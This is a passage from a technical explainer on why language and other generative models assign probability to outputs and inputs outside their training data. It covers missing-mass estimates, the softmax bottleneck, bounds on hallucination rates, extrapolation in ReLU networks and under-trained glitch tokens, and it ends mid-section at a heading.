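The second sum exceeds the first by at most 1/N. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) combines this with earlier results on how far both quantities differ from their averages. With a million observations, the estimate is within about 0.006 of the true missing mass with probability 99 per cent. With 20 observations, the same formula gives no useful bound on the error. In the ten-day weather record with seven sunny days, three rainy days and no snow, no outcome appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, but the true missing mass is 0.1.

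The missing mass measures how much probability belongs to unseen outcomes, but not which outcomes they are. Suppose a field guide lists 100 more species, the birdwatcher's model has no way to tell them apart, and only five of them live in the area. The model gives them a total probability h, divided evenly. If the missing mass is M, the part of the expected loss that depends on h is

−M log h − (1 − M) log(1 − h)

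The expected loss is lowest at h = M. With M = 0.2, the best such model gives the 100 species 0.2 in total, and 0.19 of that goes to species that never occur. The formula does not depend on how many of the 100 species live in the area. If only one did and it accounted for the whole missing mass, the best h would still be 0.2, and ε would rise to 0.198. Halving h would halve the off-support mass but add 0.044 nats to the expected loss per observation.

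This hedge is correct for a forecaster and does harm only when someone uses the forecast to generate examples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the difference with a sentence about a named person who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write reports of who ate what, where and when will write mostly false ones.

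The training loss is lowest when a model only repeats its training sample, so this hedge does not lower it. Networks hedge anyway because they cannot treat each context separately. Aboulalaâ explains that a network maps contexts with similar continuations to nearby vectors, so what it learns in one context carries over to contexts it has never seen. As a result, the network gives probability to new sentences, both valid and invalid. Developers also choose between models by their loss on held-out data, which hedging does lower.

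A larger corpus may not remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in distributions with a long tail of rare items, a roughly constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, no matter how large the dataset is.

### When no model in the family fits

Probability outside the data support can remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the data are spread evenly over two unit squares at opposite corners of a 3-by-3 box, and the model family contains only uniform distributions over axis-aligned rectangles. Any rectangle that misses part of either square has infinite loss, and the smallest rectangle that contains both squares is the whole box. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the box, and seven ninths of its samples fall outside the two squares.

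The density of p is 1/2 on the squares and the density of q is 1/9 throughout the box, so the forward KL is log 4.5, or 1.50 nats. It consists entirely of the penalty −log(1 − ε), because the model's probabilities are in the right proportions inside the squares. The log loss is log 9, or 2.20 nats, which includes 0.69 nats for the entropy of the data. A larger sample makes the fit worse in this respect, because the smallest rectangle around the examples grows towards the full box.

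The effect grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With two unit cubes at opposite corners of a ten-dimensional box of side 3, only 0.003 per cent of the samples would be valid, and the forward KL would be 10.3 nats.

Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, use a similar picture of a rectangle fitted to scattered data, and argue that a smaller rectangle inside the valid region may be preferable. They measure coverage with a capped log loss, so the loss for leaving out an example is finite. In the example with two squares, a model that covers only one square then has a lower average loss than the box whenever the cap is less than 2.20 nats above the box's loss. All of that model's samples are valid, but it assigns no probability to half of the data.

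They also describe a corpus that mixes poems by four-year-olds with papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*. A model penalized heavily for unrealistic output might do best to write only poems, which are easier to imitate. A model trained by maximum likelihood can't do that, because the mathematics papers are in the data and it must give them probability. If it is too weak to capture valid proofs, it will spread that probability over texts that read like mathematics papers, most of which will contain invalid proofs.

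Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Half of the texts it must complete begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and should continue "her mind". The other half begin with "He" instead and should continue "his mind". The preceding two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must make the same prediction. If it gives "her" probability a and "his" probability 1 − a, its error rate is ½(1 − a) + ½a, which is one half for every a. More training text can't change that, but a model that also uses the first word of the sentence can distinguish the two cases.

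### Outcomes that a network cannot rule out

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability when the logits are finite, but this by itself puts very little probability outside the data support. If an impossible token's logit is 30 below that of the most probable token, its probability is less than 10⁻¹³, and 50,000 such tokens have a combined probability of less than 10⁻⁸.

The output layer imposes a more serious limit. A language model summarises the prefix in a hidden vector h with d entries, and its output matrix W holds a vector of the same length for each token. The logit of a token is the inner product of its vector with h. Aboulalaâ puts d between 1,000 and 10,000 and the vocabulary between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Because d is much smaller than the vocabulary, the model can't set each logit independently. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

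*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the bottleneck with three tokens and a hidden vector of one entry, h. The token vectors are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. Since 0.55 lies between the other two, the logit of token 1 always lies between the logits of tokens 2 and 3, so the model can never make token 1 the least probable. Suppose the true probabilities are about 0, 0.70 and 0.30. The model's loss is lowest at h = 2.55, where it assigns probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. It then places a third of its probability on token 1, whose true probability is about 0, and its forward KL is 0.41 nats.

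The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is q − p, so its derivative with respect to h is Wᵀ(q − p). Training can make Wᵀ(q − p) zero without making q equal to p, because this only requires d weighted sums of the token probabilities to be equal under q and p. Many different distributions over the vocabulary share the same d sums.

Finlayson and colleagues used this fact to test whether the bottleneck causes errors in real models. For each output of a GPT-2 model, they checked whether a perfectly trained model could have given the same output if a token's true probability were zero, assuming a set limit on how far the model underestimates any token. If so, they did not sample that token. In settings that keep only a few likely tokens, this method scored 1.8 to 2.8 points out of 100 higher than a plain probability cut-off on Mauve, a measure of similarity to human text, at all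 four model sizes. Using more of the constraints from W raised the score further, which suggests that the bottleneck causes some errors. The evidence is limited. In the less restrictive settings, no method was best at every size. Human judges preferred the new method by only 48 per cent to 47 in one comparison and 43 to 38 in another. Nobody knows the true probabilities, which are needed to measure how much off-support mass the bottleneck creates.

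Normalising flows and most generative adversarial networks have a different limitation, because they turn random noise into an image with a continuous function. If such a function produces points in two separate clusters, it must also produce points in between. For example, suppose the noise follows a standard Gaussian and the data lie half between 0 and 1 and half between 3 and 4. The function has to cross a gap of width 2. If its slope is at most 100, the crossing takes up a range of noise values at least 0.02 wide, which has a probability of about 0.008 near the centre of the Gaussian. A steeper function can put less probability in the gap, but no continuous function can reduce it to zero. A generator that first makes a discrete choice between the clusters avoids the problem, and so does a language model, which samples discrete tokens.

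### A lower bound on the error rate

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a language model's error rate from the difficulty of recognising errors. They divide the plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and define the error rate, err, as the total probability q gives to E. They assume that the training distribution contains no errors, so every error lies outside the data support. It follows that err is at most the off-support mass ε, and any lower bound on err is also a lower bound on ε.

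They then turn the model into a classifier. It accepts a text as valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test texts come from p, and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of these texts that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Their Corollary 1 states that

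err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. The last term is δ = |q(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts the classifier accepts. It is the difference between how often accepted texts occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the data.

The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

- An error that the classifier accepts has probability 1/(2|E|) in the test and more than 1/|E| under q. Accepted errors therefore contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
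- Valid texts that the classifier rejects make up p(B)/2 of the test, where B is the set of rejected texts. The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can be on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability 1/|E| or less. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must be on errors.

Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

A model could have a low error rate despite a high misclassification rate if δ were large, but cross-entropy training tends to keep δ small. Multiply the probabilities of all the texts in A by a factor s and rescale so that everything adds up to 1 again. The expected loss changes by

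−p(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) q(A))

and at s = 1 its derivative is q(A) − p(A). Unless δ is zero, then, some simple rescaling would lower the loss. The best rescaling lowers it by at least 2δ², so a δ of 0.1 leaves at least 0.02 nats to gain, while for a δ of 0.01 the guaranteed gain is only 0.0002 nats. Training has little reason to remove such a small gap, but a small gap hardly weakens the bound either.

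This argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to make roughly such an adjustment and the loss is averaged over p. A network that has memorised its sample can have a small gap on that sample and a large one on new data. Kalai and colleagues also point to GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this is a different kind of calibration from the one these bounds use.

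### Birthdays seen once

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all in the same format, and 20 per cent of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate implies that about 20 per cent of new birthday questions from the same distribution will concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus.

For those people, the training data contain no information about the date. If the classifier accepts a fraction a of the 365 possible dates, it rejects the true date with probability 1 − a and accepts a random wrong date with probability a. Half of the test cases are true dates and half are wrong ones, so it misclassifies half of the cases for any a. These people alone contribute about 0.1 to err_iiv, so 2 err_iiv is at least about 0.2.

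Each question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The version of the bound for questions subtracts 2/364, or about 0.005, and another 0.015 to allow for chance variation in the sample. With probability 99 per cent, the error rate is therefore at least about 0.18 − δ. This bound is nearly tight, because a model that reproduces every birthday in the corpus and gives every date equal probability for everyone else has δ = 0 and an error rate just under 20 per cent.

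All of that model's mistakes are about people it never saw. The number of birthdays it saw once only indicates how many such people there are.

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. But if the data always give a date, its δ is 1 and its log loss is infinite, so cross-entropy training would never select it. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for calibrated base models. A system could avoid them by answering from a database, using a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise saying that it does not know.

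The assumption that the training data is error-free matters in practice. If a corpus contains a popular misconception, that misconception is inside the data support, and a model that matched p perfectly would generate it too.

### What the theory assumes about unseen facts

Birthdays suit the theory because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the earlier version of the bound, call such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts, by contrast, can be worked out from a rule, as when a model determines which of two numbers is larger. Under their bound, the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts seen once, minus a measure of miscalibration, provided that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

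Kalai and Vempala conclude that the bound gives no reason to expect models to invent references, because most published articles are cited or listed in many places and few references should therefore appear only once in a large corpus. Yet models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, which would make invented references a case of misspecification.

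Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the result holds without assuming calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumption about unseen statements, and if true statements are rare among all possible ones, any model with an innovation rate above zero also makes false statements, with high probability. Some lower bounds in the earlier work became useless as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not depend on the size of the corpus.

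This result follows mostly from the assumption. If nearly all unseen statements are false, and nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones, then nearly everything new that a model produces will be false. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under these assumptions a model has almost no chance of producing a true statement that it hasn't seen.

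They therefore add a set of promising candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Among a model's candidates, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each false statement on average. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, models whose training data contained more facts that appeared exactly once correctly predicted more results published after that data ended. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Probability outside the training sample can thus produce discoveries as well as errors, and how well a model tells good candidates from bad ones determines the proportions.

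### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the relationship directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They varied the share of monofacts (facts that appear exactly once in the training data) by repeating facts a random number of times, with most repeated little and a few repeated often.

The first models tested were bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. The facts were film records with six fields, such as actor, director and year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Under the theory, the error rate can be lower than the monofact rate only if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate.

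Two of the causes of off-support mass are present in these models, namely the models' limits and missing facts. A bigram model can't use the actor's name once it has reached the director's, so it can combine parts of different films even if its training data included every film. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory produced fewer false records, which suggests that part of the error came from the models' limits rather than from missing facts.

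They then fine-tuned two Transformers from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family on 10,000 invented biographies. Training sets with fewer monofacts again led to fewer false statements. They also tried to reduce errors by deliberately miscalibrating a model. In a training set with 28 per cent monofacts, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The smaller T5 model's rate of false statements fell by about 40 per cent, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly and the rate of false statements stayed high.

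| Model family | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | little change in false statements | fewer | little change |
| GPT-2 | fewer, by 8 to 10 per cent | more | little change |

Late repetition made the GPT-2 models worse, and most current language models share their basic design, so deliberate miscalibration is not a reliable cure. The theorem doesn't imply that it would be, because a larger miscalibration term only lowers the minimum error rate, and a model's actual error rate can stay above that minimum.

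Miao and Kearns think that repetition, when it works, helps because the model concentrates its probability on facts it has learned with confidence. They warn that the model may produce the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition might harm its ability to learn rules. Their experiments cover only structured facts about films and people. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and affiliations match Kalai and Vempala, so an independent replication would be useful.

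### Validity against breadth

A model that repeats a few well-known facts makes fewer errors but leaves out much of the data. Theorists have separately studied whether an algorithm can avoid this trade-off when it sees only valid examples. They treat a language as a set of strings, with no probabilities.

A toy version uses integers instead of strings. The target set contains either every integer from some lower limit upwards, such as −5, −4, −3, …, or all integers. An algorithm sees members of the set one at a time, in any order, and must produce new ones. If it always produces a number larger than any it has seen, it never makes a mistake and never runs out of new numbers. But it never produces a number below those it has seen, even if the set contains infinitely many of them.

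Suppose the algorithm must also learn to cover the whole set. After it has seen numbers down to −5, the lower limit might be −5, or there might be no limit. Including everything below −5 is wrong if the limit is −5, and stopping at −5 leaves out infinitely many valid numbers if there is no limit. An adversary can show only numbers from −5 upwards until the algorithm settles on −5 as the limit, then show −6, and so on forever, so that the algorithm never covers the set that has no limit. Therefore, no algorithm can eventually be both free of errors and complete for every set in this family.

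Das and Srivastava trace both sides of this contrast to earlier work. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that an algorithm cannot in general identify an unknown language from valid examples alone. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that an algorithm can still learn to generate new valid strings. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines the tension between validity and breadth, and compares a lack of breadth to mode collapse in generative adversarial networks. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

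These results concern the worst case, in which the adversary may choose any language in the class and present the examples in any order, so the algorithm cannot use frequencies. In ordinary training, a million examples that include −5 thousands of times and never −6 would be good evidence of a limit at −5. The setting also excludes feedback that marks invalid outputs, and it requires that errors eventually stop, whereas a trained language model can give a little probability to invalid text to cover more of the valid text.

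*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows some errors instead of requiring none. It proves that for every error rate there is a class of languages that an algorithm can generate at that rate but no lower. It also proves a similar hierarchy for algorithms that must achieve a given breadth. How much error a developer must accept therefore depends on the class of languages, and no single tradeoff between error and breadth applies to all classes. The paper leaves open when an algorithm can gain breadth by accepting a higher error rate.

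## What does training determine about inputs far from the training set?

The log loss does not constrain a model's predictions at inputs that never occur in the data. Those predictions still follow patterns, because the model uses the same weights at every input. A model may become nearly certain of one answer, fall back on an average answer, or continue a trend in a straight line, depending on the network and on how the input differs from the data.

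### Why unseen inputs have no weight

The conditional loss weights each input's KL term by p(x), so the model's predictions at an input that never occurs do not affect the loss. The data distribution also does not define p(y|x) at such an input, so any standard for a correct answer must come from outside that distribution.

Normalisation penalises off-support outputs, but not at unseen inputs, because a conditional model's probabilities sum to one separately for each input. Any probability that the weather model gives to snow at 60 °C comes from sun and rain at 60 °C and leaves its forecasts at 10 °C unchanged. Meng and colleagues' phrase "no direct constraints" understates the penalty on outputs but is accurate for unseen inputs.

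The training loss gives zero weight to every input missing from the training sample, including ordinary inputs that the model will soon receive. Held-out examples can reveal errors on those ordinary inputs, but not on inputs where p(x) = 0, because samples from the data distribution p never include them.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Suppose the other photographs all show cows in meadows. One predictor uses only the animal and another uses only the background, and both give probability 0.99 to the correct label on every photograph. Each has a loss of 0.010 nats, both on the collection and on held-out photographs from the same source. For a camel in a meadow, the first predictor gives 0.99 to "camel" and the second gives 0.99 to "cow".

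### How training settles on an answer anyway

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what chooses between such predictors. Let x₁ be +1 for a camel's shape and −1 for a cow's, and let x₂ be +1 for a desert and −1 for a meadow. The model's logit for "camel" is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the logistic function σ turns it into a probability q. With y = 1 for a camel and y = 0 for a cow, the derivatives of the log loss are

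(q − y)x₁ for w₁, and (q − y)x₂ for w₂

Because x₁ = x₂ in every training example, the two derivatives are always equal, and gradient descent never changes w₁ − w₂. This difference is the logit for a camel in a meadow, so the prediction for this unseen input stays at its initial value. The model gives "camel" a probability of 0.88 throughout training if the difference starts at 2, and 0.12 if it starts at −2. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, would pull the difference towards zero and the probability towards 0.5.

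The prediction also depends on how the input is coded. If the background takes the values +2 and −2 instead, and both weights start at zero, the derivative for w₂ is always twice the derivative for w₁, so w₂ = 2w₁ throughout training. When the logit for a camel in a desert reaches 5, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 2. The logit for a camel in a meadow is then 1 − 4 = −3, and the model gives cow a probability of 0.95. With the earlier coding, the model was undecided about this photograph, even though the new coding adds no information.

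Researchers call these influences inductive bias. The term covers anything in the architecture, the initialisation or the optimiser that selects among models that fit the data equally well. Large networks have far more weights than this one, and studies of how they behave away from their training data have found results that seem to conflict.

### Near-certainty far from the data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that a ReLU classifier gives one class a probability close to 1 when the input moves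 far enough in almost any direction.

The proof follows a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray never re-enters a region it has left, and after finitely many crossings it stays in one region. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. The lead of the logit with the highest rate grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have exactly the same rates in any region, which one would expect of any normally trained network. If the leading logit is ahead by 0.3 and gains 0.1 per unit of distance, a two-class model is 79 per cent confident after 10 units and 99.997 per cent confident after 100.

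This argument depends only on the architecture, not on the training data or the loss. Hein and colleagues contrast this architecture with radial basis function networks, whose units respond less the farther an input lies from particular training examples. Far from all of those examples, every logit approaches zero, so each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Either kind of network can be trained with the same cross-entropy loss.

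Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until a trained network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The scaled inputs are no longer valid images, since pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when they moved the pixel values back into that range, the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the inputs for each dataset.

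They also tested the networks on ordinary images of the wrong kind. The table gives the average probability of each network's preferred class.

| Training set | Its own test images | Other image collections | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.46 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.61 |

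Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but an equal split would be 0.1 for the first three networks and 0.01 for the last.

One of their comparisons is close to an experimental version of the two camel predictors. They trained a second CIFAR-10 network on batches that were half noise, with a target of equal probability for every class on the noise. Both networks misclassified 8.87 per cent of the test photographs. On noise images, the first network's average confidence was 0.825 and the second's was 0.100. But the second network's low confidence was limited to noise of roughly the kind it was trained on. A search near noise images found inputs that raised its average confidence to 0.985.

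### Falling back on an average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards the optimal constant solution. This is the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For cross-entropy, it is the frequency of each label in the training data.

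Their experiments used convolutional networks and Transformers on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred and noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and medical images from other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs and recorded the average probability it gave to "new". This score is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can. As the score rose, predictions came closer to the constant solution under all three losses tested. Under one of these losses, networks predicted the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar images. This rules out the explanation that all of a network's outputs shrink towards zero.

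Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the signal that passes between layers. A trained layer responds mainly to the few directions that features of training inputs occupy. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer and the constant terms, or biases, dominate the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining constants produced an output close to the optimal constant solution. Their theory explains this match only if the training examples nearest the decision boundary have about the same label frequencies as the whole dataset.

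The pattern has exceptions. A digit classifier's predictions moved away from the constant solution on images that an attacker had altered to mislead it. The predictions of a network that estimates age from faces moved towards the constant solution when the images were blurred, but away from it when speckled noise was added. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images, because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, and models are often less confident on inputs they misclassify, even familiar ones.

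A model's default answer on unfamiliar inputs depends on what it was trained to predict. In one test with ten classes, the reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong label and 0 for abstaining. The best constant estimate of the reward is −3.5 for any label and 0 for abstaining, so networks that predicted rewards abstained more often as the images grew less familiar. Ordinary classifiers never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training data.

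### Reconciling the two results

Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size, while Hein and colleagues' theorem lets the size grow without limit. A ReLU network whose only constants are in its last layer shows how both results can hold. If x is multiplied by a positive factor α, the logits become

b + α g(x)

where b is the vector of constants and g(x) is the contribution of the original input. For an unfamiliar image of normal brightness, g(x) may be small, and then b largely determines the prediction. As α grows, g(x) determines it instead.

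For example, take two equally common classes with b = 0. A familiar image with a difference of 6 between its logits gets a confidence of 0.998. An unfamiliar image with a difference of 0.6 gets 0.65, which is closer to the constant answer of 0.5. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's pixel values by 20 raises its difference to 12 and its confidence to 0.99999.

The table of confidences fits this account. All four networks were less confident on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues describe, but their outputs were still far from the constant answer. The drift also isn't steady. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on noise than on any of the collections of real images, although noise looks less like its training data. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

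### Continuing in a straight line

Xu and colleagues studied networks that predict a number and are trained to minimise squared error, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood for a Gaussian with fixed variance. For ReLU networks without a specialised structure, predictions along a line from the origin became linear almost as soon as the line left the range of the training data. Straight lines fitted to these predictions always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, the slope converges to a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance.

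Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. If it continues past x = 1 in a straight line with the slope at that point, which is 2, it predicts 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9, and 19 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. The error grows with distance, even though the network can fit the function very well between −1 and 1. When a classifier's logits grow in a straight line, it becomes nearly certain of its predictions far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues describe.

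The network can correctly extrapolate a linear relationship, but only if the training data surround the origin in every direction. The errors were much larger when one input had the same value in every example or when some inputs were always negative. When an input never varies, the data do not separate its effect from the effect of something else, which is also the problem with the background of the camel photographs.

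Xu and colleagues also changed the form of the input. They trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity, first from the objects' masses, positions and velocities, and then with an added quantity for each pair of objects: mass times displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity can be computed from the masses and positions, so it adds no information, but it leaves the network with only a linear relationship to learn. Adding it made little difference within the range of the training data, so a test set drawn from p would hardly have distinguished the two versions, but it greatly reduced the error at unseen masses and distances.

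### Tokens that never occur in training

Language models provide a natural experiment, because their vocabulary can include tokens that never appear in the training text, either as inputs or as outputs. Developers build the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model and often from different text. The code model StarCoder2, for example, has several tokens of run-together Latin filler text that came from one Java file illustrating long variable names. If the training text contains no such files, these tokens stay in the vocabulary but never occur in training.

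Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain why training treats a token's input and output roles differently. If token v never occurs as an output, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output vector is q(v)h at every position in the training text, where q(v) is the model's probability for v and h is the network's hidden vector. Each step therefore moves the output vector slightly away from h. Missing tokens all receive similar updates, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction, which gives them very low logits.

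A token also has an input vector, which enters the calculation only when the token appears in the prefix. If the token never appears in training, the gradient of the loss with respect to this vector is exactly zero at every step, so the vector keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. If weight decay removes 0.003 per cent of the vector at each step, about 5 per cent of its length is left after 100,000 steps and almost nothing after 500,000. The first version of the OLMo language model applied no weight decay to these vectors. Version 1.7 did, and its vectors for tokens absent from the training data are close to zero. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, so the updates that make a token less likely as an output also change its input vector, although they carry no information about the token's meaning.

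Land and Bartolo used these traces to find such tokens. They ranked tokens by the length of the input vector or, in models with shared vectors, by how closely the output vector matched the direction of those of known unused tokens. They then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent with three highly repetitive prompts designed to make the model repeat each token, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent. On OLMo v1.7, this found 175 tokens. The same test on all 49,575 tokens found 191, so the ranking missed 16.

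| Model | Source of the tokeniser | Confirmed tokens | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | the model's own training data | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | made for GPT-2 | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenAI's, with additions | 462 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | OpenAI's, with additions | 2,047 | 2,968 |

Typically, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary failed the test. Failure rates were highest in models with borrowed tokenisers, as one would expect if the cause is a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's. The token that gave the paper its title, " SolidGoldMagikarp", failed in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2.

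These counts do not isolate how a model handles a token as input. To repeat a token, a model has to both read and produce it, and training has lowered the token's probability as an output whether or not the model can read it. AI21's Jamba model, for example, never gave its start-of-text marker an output probability above about 10⁻⁸, although the marker clearly occurred in training. The likely reason is that the marker occurred only as an input.

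Misreadings are better evidence about inputs far from the training set. The programmer Simon Willison describes how GPT-4, asked to repeat " davidjl", treated it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string has its own token, possibly because a Reddit user of that name posted more than 160,000 times in a forum for counting. Two of the three misreadings keep the letters j, d and l, which suggests that the token's vector held some information and that the token was rare in training rather than absent.

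Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model they tested from before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens of this kind. GPT-4o has a new tokeniser with different problem tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Claude 2.1 failed on some candidate tokens. The Claude 3 models failed on none, but the candidates came from the Claude 2 tokeniser, so this is weak evidence about Claude 3.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* counts about 936 tokens with unusually short vectors in gpt-oss, a later open-weight model from OpenAI. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 201,088-token vocabulary listed in the model card, which is within Land and Bartolo's usual range. A reader of the article objected that many things affect a vector's length, and that inferring little training from short vectors assumes weight decay on these vectors and separate vectors for inputs and outputs. Both assumptions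 matter, for the reasons above, so these tokens are only suspected of being under-trained.

### Unfamiliar prompts made of familiar parts

Most unfamiliar prompts are new combinations of common tokens, so every vector they use has been trained and the network can draw on similar contexts. A token missing from the training data is a harder case because its own vector is untrained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes "glitch tokens", which cause erratic output, to having too few occurrences for a stable vector to form.

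*GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair tokens with untrained vectors by changing how the tokeniser splits the text around them, without changing the model's weights. This can work only if the model can process the same characters when they are split into other tokens. If the repair works, the failure came from the untrained vector rather than from the unusual string.

Some recent detectors rely on how a model responds to a token. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. Uncertainty after an untrained token resembles the drift towards an average answer that Kang and colleagues found. But this search will miss tokens that lead to confident nonsense, so its successes can't show whether uncertainty is the more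 common response.

### Rare inputs

An error at an input that does occur adds to the average loss, but the amount depends on the weight p(x), which can be large or almost zero. Suppose a question has one correct answer and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.01. If the question makes up a tenth of the training examples, the error adds 0.46 nats to the average loss. If it makes up a millionth, the error adds 0.0000046 nats.

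A penalty this small has to compete with everything else that affects the weights. Suppose the correct answer to a question is always "yes", the model gives it probability σ(z), and z is a weight that affects no other prediction. Training with a penalty on large weights minimises

−p(x) log σ(z) + (λ/2) z²

and the minimum is where p(x) σ(−z) = λz. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the results are:

| Frequency of the question, p(x) | Probability of "yes" | Contribution to the average loss, in nats |
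|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.0002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.51 | 0.000007 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The rarest questions get the worst answers and contribute least to the loss. At a frequency of 0.00001, the model does little better than a coin toss, even though the answer in its training data is consistent. In a real network, z would also affect the answers to other questions, and the model could learn the answer to a rare question from similar common ones.

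Land and Bartolo found the same gradual change in OLMo v1.7. The indicators they used to find tokens missing from the training data correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude and not only among the rarest tokens.

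## What happens after a sequence model makes a mistake the data never contains?

A language model takes its own output as input. If it writes a token that never follows the current prefix in the data, the longer prefix has probability zero under p. The loss penalises that first wrong token but does not constrain what the model writes after it, so two models with the same loss can produce texts of very different quality.

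### How the loss weights each prefix

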